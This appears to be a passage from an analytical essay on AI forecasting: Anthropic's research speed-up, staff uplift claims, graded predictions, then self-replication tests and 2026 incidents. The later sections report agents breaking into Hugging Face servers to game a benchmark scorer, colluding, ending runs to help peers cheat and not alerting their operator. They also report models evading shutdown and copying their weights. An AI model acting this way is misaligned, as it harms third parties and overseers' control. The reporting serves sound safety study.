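Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, then changed his mind. His main technical objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but said much less about the compute researchers use for experiments. Cotra's derivation assumes that experiment compute stayed on trend. He thinks it almost certainly didn't, because a company whose researchers suddenly get more done has strong reason to give them more chips.

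Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{experiment compute})^{0.45}.$$

If experiment compute is twice its trend level, software improves $2^{0.45} \approx 1.37$ times as fast. If software accounts for two-thirds of progress, overall progress is then about 1.24 times as fast, even without any help from AI.

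The effect on labour uplift is larger than one would expect from that small number. Under the same formula, software has to improve 2.5 times as fast to double overall progress. This would take an uplift of $2.5^{1/0.55} \approx 5.3$ from labour alone, but only 3 with twice the experiment compute. Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, after allowing for the extra computing power he expects Anthropic to have bought.

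The spending figures are compatible with this but don't establish it. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI has found that most compute spending at AI companies goes to experiments. But fourfold annual growth is the existing trend, and Tadepalli's argument requires growth above it. Total spending also includes the cost of serving customers, which has presumably risen rapidly along with revenue. Yearly figures for Anthropic's experiment compute would settle the matter, but outsiders don't have them.

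Even if he is right about the chips, AI may have contributed to the speed-up indirectly, by making Anthropic's researchers more productive and so leading the company to buy the chips. The source of the speed-up still matters for a forecast, because better software can be copied at once to every machine the company owns, while more chips have to be paid for and built. A company that already spends $40 billion a year can't keep quadrupling its spending for long.

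The objection also affects how strongly the speed-up supports the idea of an intelligence explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into stages: more capable AI provides more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort makes AI more capable. He thinks METR's report is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, because the AI is better at it than he had realised and improving faster. He thinks the report is only moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence.

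The step from capability to labour looks much stronger to him than it did before, because a modest rise in capability brought a large rise in labour. The step from labour to total effort looks a little stronger, because progress roughly doubled without a shortage of experiments. That rules out the view, which he has heard from economists, that research always moves at the speed of its scarcest input. Computing power could still run short later, which he always found more plausible.

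Davidson wrote this before Tadepalli's posts, and he assumed that growth in labour had sped up while growth in compute had not. If experiment compute also jumped, the economists' view is more plausible than he allows. But Davidson points out that anyone who accepts the faster progress and doubts that AI supplied the labour has to believe that research effort produces more progress than people thought, which strengthens the last stage of the loop. He also expects progress to become two to three times as fast once AI fully automates AI research, even if it never accelerates beyond that.

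### What the staff say

Cotra noticed that her estimate of a tenfold uplift matched reports from Anthropic's employees, who said in October that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast, on average. Anthropic collected these answers through informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji reactions, and METR treats them as very loose evidence.

METR (2026) had raised similar concerns in its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, writing that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from people about their productivity.

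It is also unclear what "12 times as fast" means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict reading of a smaller claim, that AI makes staff four times as productive. On this reading, Anthropic would be just as happy to lose AI altogether if its technical staff could instead do everything four times as fast, including meetings, reading and thinking. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Mythos had this large an effect.

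Tadepalli uses the strict reading to argue against the high figures. His earlier explainer had used an uplift of 7, enough to produce an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.6. By Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 7 would also imply that Anthropic would rather lose 91% of its experiment compute than its frontier AI, since $7^{-0.55/0.45} \approx 0.09$. If four times as many researchers are worth only twice the speed, it would also imply that Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than lose its frontier AI, since $1/7^2$ is about 2%. He suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject both statements.

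OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's computing power or headcount they would give up to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. The median answers were 30% of computing power or 40% of headcount. Tadepalli calculates that either answer implies an uplift of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%. He expects the true uplift to be higher, but not by much.

This is the best argument against the tenfold figure, but OpenAI's question compares today's AI with an older model, so it leaves out whatever that model was already contributing. That matters less for explaining METR's result, because METR also measured a change since late 2025 and not the whole effect of AI. It matters a lot for the comparison with Anthropic's figure of 12 if Anthropic's employees were comparing today's AI with no AI. The two companies may also simply differ. People are probably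 no better at imagining their team with 40% fewer members than at judging how much faster they work.

Cotra doesn't seem to find the implications absurd. She writes that Anthropic probably could not have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people. On that view, giving up 98% of the headcount would be about a fair trade for the speedup. Asking Anthropic's staff OpenAI's question would be an easy way to test who is right.

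Tadepalli also plausibly explains how people could sincerely say that AI makes them 12 times as productive. He wrote his review of METR's report in eight hours with AI and thinks it would have taken a working week without it. That is a fivefold gain, but only for one burst of work, and people asked about AI will remember such days. He adds that people who readily say "12 times" might hesitate to say "1,100% more productive".

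### Code written and research led

Of the things companies can measure without asking for opinions, the amount of code is the easiest to count, but it exaggerates productivity gains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers contributed eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026, and calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. By the third quarter, the figure was over 45 times the 2024 level, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported in October. Even if all that code were as valuable as the old code, and coding took up half of researchers' time, research output would rise by a factor of only $\sqrt{45}$, or about 6.7, under METR's formula.

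*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic in September, proposes three things for the public to track: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude models supplied the ratings behind this estimate, so it depends on AI's judgement of its own role.

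The date this rise implies depends on the curve fitted to it. A straight line through those two points reaches 100% in early 2028, while an S-shaped curve passes 90% in early 2027. Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, which Mowshowitz quotes, falls between them. Todd projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be near full automation by the end of that year.

The share of work that AI does doesn't convert directly into research speed. If Claude did 26% of a fixed workload instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go $1/0.74$, or about 1.35, times as fast. For a tenfold speedup, AI would also have to make people more than seven times as fast at the 74% they still lead.

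### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its figures in early September. Until June, its research agents together ran for fewer hours than its human researchers worked. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that by mid-August they ran for 3.1 workdays per human workday. Fortune (2026) described this as more than three days of research *output* for each human day, but the ratio measures running time, and an agent may get much more or much less done in an hour than a person. A researcher at the 90th percentile of usage uses more than $7,000 of AI processing a day.

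The number of experiments per active researcher also reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. The Rundown AI points out that computing power had grown too, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from the agents. Tadepalli's problem therefore applies at OpenAI as well. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents produced. A person had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

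Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI was writing most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen steadily. Google DeepMind credited Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and investment in the organisation. The company hasn't been entirely consistent about this. In an interview published at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

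Tadepalli treats DeepMind's recovery as evidence that internal AI is not yet decisive. Six months earlier, DeepMind's best public model was far behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and he had assumed that their better internal models would keep them ahead. If internal AI were already decisive, DeepMind's weaker internal models should have left it further behind, but by November its new public models had largely closed the gap. He accepts that the other two companies may still lead in unreleased models. DeepMind also has enormous computing resources, which could have made up for a smaller boost from internal AI. Its recovery is therefore evidence against any company already having a permanent lead, but weaker evidence about whether Anthropic has sped up.

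Finally, he calls people's updates on such evidence "suspiciously asymmetric", and notes that some posted about feeling physically ill when METR's report came out. If one company's doubled pace is a reason to expect superintelligence sooner, then a rival's report of no speed-up, or a survey implying an uplift of 1.3, should be a reason to expect it somewhat later.

People who follow this closely were surprised. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz, who made only minor changes to his own forecast, replies that insiders had been saying for months that progress was this fast, and that six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5. He argues that people who changed their forecasts substantially in November were correcting an earlier mistake.

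Some asymmetry is also justified, because the date of the first superintelligence depends mainly on the fastest company. In addition, METR is an outside evaluator, while DeepMind and OpenAI were describing themselves. But when three companies produce noisy estimates, the highest is likely to be high partly by chance, so a forecaster who relies on it alone will tend to expect too much. This is a reason to put Anthropic's true speed-up somewhat below two, which a labour uplift of 3 to 6 would be enough to explain.

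## How earlier forecasts of AI progress turned out

AI results had also exceeded forecasts before METR's report. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of AI progress with what superforecasters, AI experts, company leaders and Todd himself had expected. Nearly everyone had underestimated progress, superforecasters and the public most and experts somewhat less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Over a longer period, forecasts of early arrival have done much worse. People have been predicting superhuman machines since the 1960s, and every predicted date so far has passed without one.

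### Benchmark scores

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The best AI had solved 2% of them when the publication AI Digest began asking people to forecast AI progress in 2025. The 421 participants gave a median forecast of 40% for the end of the year, and the result was 40.7%. Epoch AI scored the survey and found that this accuracy was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model with a score of about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards.

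Todd made his own forecast in August 2025, as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. He expected 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more than most panelists expected. The score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. So most of the panel expected less for the end of 2026 than AI Digest's volunteers had expected for the end of 2025. The volunteers were mostly junior people who expected HLMI early. At least on this question, their forecast was more accurate than the panel's, even though the panelists had stronger credentials and several more months of news.

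Todd blames part of the miss on arithmetic. He hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-curve, so the natural scale for them is the log-odds,

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

On this scale, 2% is −3.9, 40.7% is −0.4 and 94% is 2.8. The score rose 3.5 units during 2025 and 3.1 over the next nine months, so the second rise was not unusually large. Extending the 2025 rise in a straight line would have given about 96% for the end of 2026, but starting the line just after o3, at 24%, would have given only 60%. The better scale removes one mistake, but forecasters still face the harder problem of deciding which past period to treat as the trend. Todd often forecast a rate between the slow trend before 2024 and the faster one since, and the faster one continued.

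On AI Digest's other questions about 2025, the volunteers did well on average, though they missed some answers by a lot.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
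| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Some volunteers also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of those ranges contained it, so these volunteers judged their uncertainty fairly well. For revenue, 58% of the ranges contained the answer.

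Earlier forecasts also underestimated benchmark scores. Between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 80 superforecasters and 89 subject experts. By mid-2025, 38 of its questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall. According to its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated language models' scores on three well-known tests, the superforecasters by more. Participants overestimated progress in climate technology, so general pessimism about technology can't explain the error. An earlier analysis of a Metaculus tournament, published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, also found that forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and publication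 counts.

### A famous mathematics problem

The largest forecasting error was about the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar prize. In December 2024 AI Impacts asked AI researchers when AI would solve a long-standing open problem of this kind. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054, 29 years away. In September 2026 AI seems to have solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds up, it took 21 months, and the researchers were off by a factor of about 17. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems.

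Other groups' forecasts were better, but still not good. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) had only 17 forecasters, whose median forecast was December 2035. Their question was stricter, since the AI had to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal had to publish the proof. In 2025 the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve such a problem by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of the experts gave 30% or less and another quarter gave 81% or more.

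A 60% chance by 2040 comes to only about 7% by September 2026 if the chance is the same every year. Todd, who had studied the subject more than most, also gave 7%, for December 2027. One event with a 7% chance happening wouldn't count for much if other people had erred in the other direction, but hardly anyone did. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted what happened, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

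Todd had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. In mathematics the gap seems to have been small, since the Navier–Stokes solution came in the same month that FrontierMath scores reached 94%. This is the best case so far of a benchmark correctly indicating original work, though mathematics is the field where answers are easiest to check.

### Revenue, jobs and growth

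The volunteers' revenue forecast started from the survey's outdated figure of $4.7 billion, but the three companies' revenue rate at the end of 2024 was nearer $6.4 billion. Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue actually grew nearly fivefold. The next year's forecast was also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and they passed $100 billion by July. Todd may have overcorrected with a median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year.

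Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. This is consistent with the revenue surprise, because $100 billion is only about a third of one percent of US GDP. AI was used for 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, moderately more than the typical forecast of 4%. Public alarm grew more slowly than AI Digest's volunteers expected (last row of the table).

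### Grading *AI 2027*

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put overall progress at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. A pace of 50% would mean that a quantity takes 20 months to reach a level that it reaches in 10 months in the scenario. The worst benchmark miss was on SWE-Bench Verified, where the score was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion, slightly ahead of the $18 billion in the scenario.

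The 65% depends on some debatable choices. It is an average across categories of prediction. A plain average of the 15 individual predictions is 75%, but seven of those concern computing power. METR's time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace in a central run of the group's April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace shown in a graph the group shared with readers, which contained an error. A reader who relied on the graph would reasonably say the forecast was too fast.

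In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. It had also dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions as out of date, which removed some of the worst results, so actual progress may have sped up by less than the increase suggests. Todd's revenue comparison favours the scenario, which has the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion.

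Predictions about politics and companies were less accurate. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects and makes computing power a priority by mid-2026, but there is no sign that it did. The scenario's leading company is also three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the AI Futures Project judged the actual lead to be two months at most.

These grades are unstable. In August, the estimated effect of AI on AI research was far behind the scenario, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of the starting point. In November, METR's report put a closely related measure five months ahead of it.

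Naam grades *AI 2027* much lower because he compares it with work inside companies. He calculates that the scenario's task lengths at 80% success are 111 times those OpenAI found in its own research and 114 times Google's, a gap of nearly seven doublings. The AI Futures Project based its grade on METR's self-contained test tasks, so both results could be correct. If they are, the 75% pace describes progress on tests much better than progress on real work.

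### Dates that have passed

I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century (jefftk 2026, *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*). In 1993 the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge predicted one within thirty years. Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous website that collects expired predictions from 1958 onwards, lists Vinge's forecast and a 1996 calculation by Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on AI risk, that put a runaway acceleration in 2021.

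Lists of failed forecasts are weaker evidence than they look. Until an event happens, only forecasts that put it too early can be proven wrong, so the lists would be the same today whether superintelligence were due in 2028 or 2128. They do show that clever people have held confident views on this with very little evidence, which is a reason to distrust confidence more than to prefer late dates.

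Some recent predictions by well-known figures can now be checked against events. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five of them by September and counted one as correct, the prediction of a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The oldest was a prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. Hinton has since admitted the mistake, as Bolt (2026) reported in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*.

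The fourth missed prediction later came true at one company. jessicata's *2025 in AI predictions* records that in March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI to be writing 90% of code in "3 to 6 months". Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's own code in September 2026, 18 months after the prediction, according to the securities filing that Infobae reported. That is near the slow end of Todd's rule of thumb, which is that what company leaders expect in six months takes six to 18. In the ledger, a late arrival is a failure, while Todd counts it as nearly right, which explains most of the difference between their verdicts on company leaders.

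Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, which is now close. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at about 6%, using a more precise definition of the term than Anthropic's.

Some sets of forecasts don't err consistently in one direction. In 2016, AI Impacts surveyed researchers, who predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. After ChatGPT's release, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* concluded that their predictions had been about right overall. The State of AI Report (2026), an investor's annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018, counting 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

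### From benchmarks to superintelligence

AI Digest's volunteers were about right on benchmarks, but this is weak evidence for their median HLMI forecast of 2030. The AI Futures Project itself calls that kind of inference naive, and the volunteers' scores on the benchmark questions differed little by when they expected HLMI. Those who expected it by 2030 had a mean score of −0.014, and those who expected it later had a mean of +0.059, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2. A difference that small could easily be chance ($p = 0.39$).

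In Bayesian terms, evidence moves the odds between two views by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it:

$$\frac{P(\text{short} \mid \text{scores})}{P(\text{long} \mid \text{scores})} = \frac{P(\text{short})}{P(\text{long})} \times \frac{P(\text{scores} \mid \text{short})}{P(\text{scores} \mid \text{long})}.$$

If both camps predicted the 2025 scores about equally well, the last ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change. The camps did differ on some details. For example, the short-timelines group gave higher forecasts on FrontierMath. But people with long timelines may, like Erdil, doubt what benchmarks measure rather than how fast scores will rise.

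There are also fewer tests here than questions. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks rise and fall together. If forecasting errors on $n$ questions have an average correlation of $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With five benchmarks and an assumed correlation of 0.8, that is 1.2 questions. Todd's list of misses has the same weakness, since a single faster-than-expected trend would produce nearly all of them.

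Judging forecasts over a short period can lead to errors in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reported having thought that models might manage eight-hour tasks by August 2025. They managed tasks of about two hours, and the AI Futures Project also lengthened its timelines that summer. Within 15 months, models could manage tasks longer than 24 hours, and Greenblatt was underestimating progress. A year or two is also too short to show how large some errors will become. Someone who assumes a doubling time of seven months when the true one is four will be wrong by a factor of 2.4 after one year and by a factor of 14 after three.

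The choice of questions also affects how accurate earlier forecasts appear. People build benchmarks from tasks that are easy to mark and slightly beyond current AI, and companies then train for those tasks. Todd's mathematics example is striking partly because he could pick it, with hindsight, from a survey about many milestones. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar (2023) found only limited evidence that superforecasters' skill carries over to AI or to questions decades away, so their good record elsewhere doesn't make their AGI dates reliable either.

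*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) distinguishes the direction of AI progress from its speed and scale. The scored forecasts support people who expected fast progress, both on direction and on speed over a year or two. They do not test the step from automated research to superintelligence, because that step has not happened yet.

### What to correct

Forecasts of AI capabilities by superforecasters and the public need the largest correction. Their dates for tasks that a computer can mark should move much earlier, as should the dates researchers give in surveys. No fixed multiplier will work for AGI, though. Dividing every wait by 17, as the mathematics problem might suggest, would turn the 2047 date for HLMI that researchers gave in October 2023 into early 2025, which has already passed. Their AGI dates should still move some years earlier, because they must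 rest partly on a pace that was too slow, but the record doesn't show how many. The panel's spring 2026 forecast of 2050 already reflects some of the faster-than-expected progress.

AI Digest's volunteers showed no general bias in their benchmark forecasts, but their revenue forecasts were too low. Their 2030 date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is about as plausible as it was before 2025. Forecasters who expected little change in GDP and employment by now were right.

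Todd's rule amounts to multiplying the wait that company leaders predict by between one and three. The companies' earliest date for AI research done without people is 2027. If they mean late 2027, the rule gives a range from the end of that year to early 2030. The rule is based on predictions made about six months ahead, so it is a rough guide to the 2027 date and a poor one to superintelligence.

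If progress continued at 70% to 90% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, the scenario's schedule would take 1.1 to 1.4 times as long. The AI Futures Project has already made this adjustment using a pace of 75%, which put the arrival of an Automated Coder in mid-2027. The adjustment is reasonable up to that milestone. Later dates depend on how much AI speeds up AI research, and the accuracy of the scenario's predictions about revenue and test scores in 2025 and 2026 gives no reason to move those dates in either direction.

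## Tests and incidents of AI acting without permission

Until 2026, anyone forecasting when AI would act against its operators' wishes had little to go on except laboratory tests. Then, in July, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into another company's servers without anyone telling them to. An AI system can only do this if it has the capability, an opportunity (a badly guarded server, say) and the inclination to try:

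$$P(\text{act}) = P(\text{able}) \times P(\text{opening} \mid \text{able}) \times P(\text{tries} \mid \text{able, opening}).$$

Most of the evidence concerns only one of these three factors. A test that orders an agent to attack an easy target measures only its capability, even if the agent gets a perfect score.

### Replication tests

In 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, a test of the skills an AI model needs to replicate autonomously. It covers getting money and computing power, obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), running a copy on new hardware, and keeping that copy running. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks.

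That score is less impressive than it sounds, because a model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. A model that succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt passes with probability $1-(1-p)^{10}$, which reaches 50% when $p$ is about 7%. RepliBench also tests each skill separately, while real replication requires all of them in a row. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves and keep the copies running.

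Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence by telling each agent to break into a server, copy a model onto it and start the copy. Each server had one easily exploited flaw and no further defences.

| Model | Released | Runs | Refused | Success when it didn't refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 0% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 43 | 14% | 16% | 14% |
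| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 40 | 10% | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 50 | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 127 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 82 | 56% | 33% | 15% |

The Claude models went from 6% to 81% in nine months. The refusals are limited evidence about inclination, since they show what a model does when a person asks it to replicate, not what it would do unasked.

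None of these models copied itself, because their weights are on company servers that the agents couldn't reach. Air and colleagues gave them the weights of Qwen, a Chinese model that anyone can download, to copy instead. Qwen models copied themselves, and the best succeeded in 33% of the runs it didn't refuse. In one demonstration, a Qwen model small enough to run on a single high-end chip spread from a machine in Canada to servers in the United States, Finland and India. Each copy launched the next attack, and the chain took 2 hours 41 minutes with no human help after the first prompt.

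A population of copies grows if each copy makes, on average, more than one other before somebody removes it. At a success rate of 6% this takes about 17 attempts per copy, and at 33% about three. The test gave copies more opportunities than they would usually have, because its servers were easy to break into and had chips powerful enough to run the model, which most servers don't.

Anthropic and OpenAI now give replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic once made it a trigger for stricter safeguards but had dropped that trigger by 2026, and OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer affects releases. This may leave forecasters with fewer published measurements while success rates are rising.

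### Disobedience in experiments

Other experiments test whether a model is inclined to disobey by giving it the means and a reason. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which leading models, told that they would be replaced, sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server. In a 2025 study, more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when they were under operational pressure and had access to a computer cluster. The Institute for Security and Technology lists further cases in which AI systems got around a shutdown mechanism to continue a task, rewrote their own instructions to preserve their goals, or deleted the models meant to replace them.

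The usual objection is that these settings are contrived. When a researcher tells a model that it is about to be replaced and leaves it an obvious way out, the scenario resembles the opening of a familiar story. The model may simply be continuing that story, in which case its behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do in ordinary work.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) addressed this objection by grading 19 studies. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured what it was supposed to measure, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether the result would carry over to real use. No study did well on the last point. The team rated the evidence for self-preservation and for strategic deception "weakly plausible", and the evidence for autonomous replication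 "speculative", because the two studies of replication disagreed. These labels describe the quality of the evidence, so "weakly plausible" does not mean unlikely.

They reply that researchers can't responsibly create realistic conditions for the most dangerous behaviour, so the evidence may stay weak even if the danger is real. This is true, but it only explains why good evidence is missing. They also acknowledge that striking results attract more attention than null results, which probably makes their sample look more alarming than the full body of research.

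Artificial tests can also miss bad behaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the model's most worrying behaviour appeared only once staff were using it internally, after a new 24-hour review meant to catch such problems. Long tasks on a real network are hard to reproduce in a day of testing.

Shutdown experiments are also ambiguous. A model may disable a shutdown mechanism to preserve itself, or only because being shut down would stop it from finishing its task. In the second case, the model should allow itself to be shut down when that helps the task.

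### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In early July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. It had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) attributes about 95% of what followed to an unreleased research model and about 5% to the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

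The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. OpenAI had instructed each one to break into a particular program through one specified weakness, and had warned that any other route would count as failure. It had also meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from each other. But perhaps 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible by the permitted route. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the attack.

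About 1,200 agents began exchanging messages, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that the models had been trying to get the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that the main aim was to learn how the automatic scoring worked. Within hours of making contact, the agents could produce the correct answers by cheating, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

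The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and credentials. The company detected the intrusion, removed the intruders and rebuilt the affected machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. The company did not yet know whose AI had attacked it. On 19 July, activity inside OpenAI's systems set off an alarm there, and the next day OpenAI's staff connected this activity to Hugging Face.

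The agents had broken in on 11 July, so their operator did not know what they had done for nine days. By then, much of the activity had died down, partly because many agents, including the main coordinators, had reached the end of their runs. OpenAI then locked away the research model and paused some of its training. One of its teams had already noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the warning did not reach the people who handled the later incident.

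This incident is much stronger evidence of inclination than the experiments, because nobody designed the situation to tempt the agents into an attack. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking a real company was outside their task. One continued anyway, explaining "task impossible, peers doing it", according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main phase, more than 90% quickly joined in. Some refused, and a few acted to stop others from moving private data, but investigators found none that alerted OpenAI.

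The inclination was a narrow one, though. The agents wanted a passing mark, and when they wrote about tampering with their own records, they were trying to fool the scorer and not people. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that helped produce the research model, and that training had then reinforced it. The agents' messages don't reveal a plan to escape human control. (Wijk and colleagues had only six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read the records, so they may have missed things.)

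Several agents deliberately crashed or ended their own runs to gather information that would help the others cheat. This is also relevant to the shutdown experiments, because it fits persistence at a task better than a general drive to survive. The evidence is imperfect, since the recruiters looked for agents with little left to lose, and a model still exists after one of its runs ends.

Opportunity mattered a great deal. When OpenAI later tested how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, the rate fell by as much as a factor of 100 or more if the model had the standard instructions and software of ChatGPT. This is reassuring about any single agent, but less so about a large number of them. If each of $N$ agents independently starts something like this with probability $q$, the chance that at least one does is

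$$1 - (1-q)^N.$$

Suppose $q$, the chance that any one agent starts an attack, is one in 10,000. With 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one starts an attack is 86%. If $q$ is a hundred times smaller, that chance falls to 2%, but with two million agents it is 86% again. This calculation assumes that agents act independently, but in July, agents that would probably not have started an attack joined one already under way.

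The attack made some recent assessments look dated. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, loss of control would require AI to combine several skills over long periods in the real world, which was "beyond current systems". Five months later, agents did this for several days, though people detected and stopped them. Uuk and colleagues, whose evidence ends in mid-2025, rated situational awareness "weakly implausible". The July 2026 agents had read the paper describing their test and planned around the test's scoring, though they got an important detail wrong.

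### Other incidents in 2026

AISI had its own incident two weeks later. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. About a fifth of the Mythos 5 runs included unauthorised actions, but most of the actions came from a single agent's sustained effort, so that fraction is a poor estimate of how often it would happen again.

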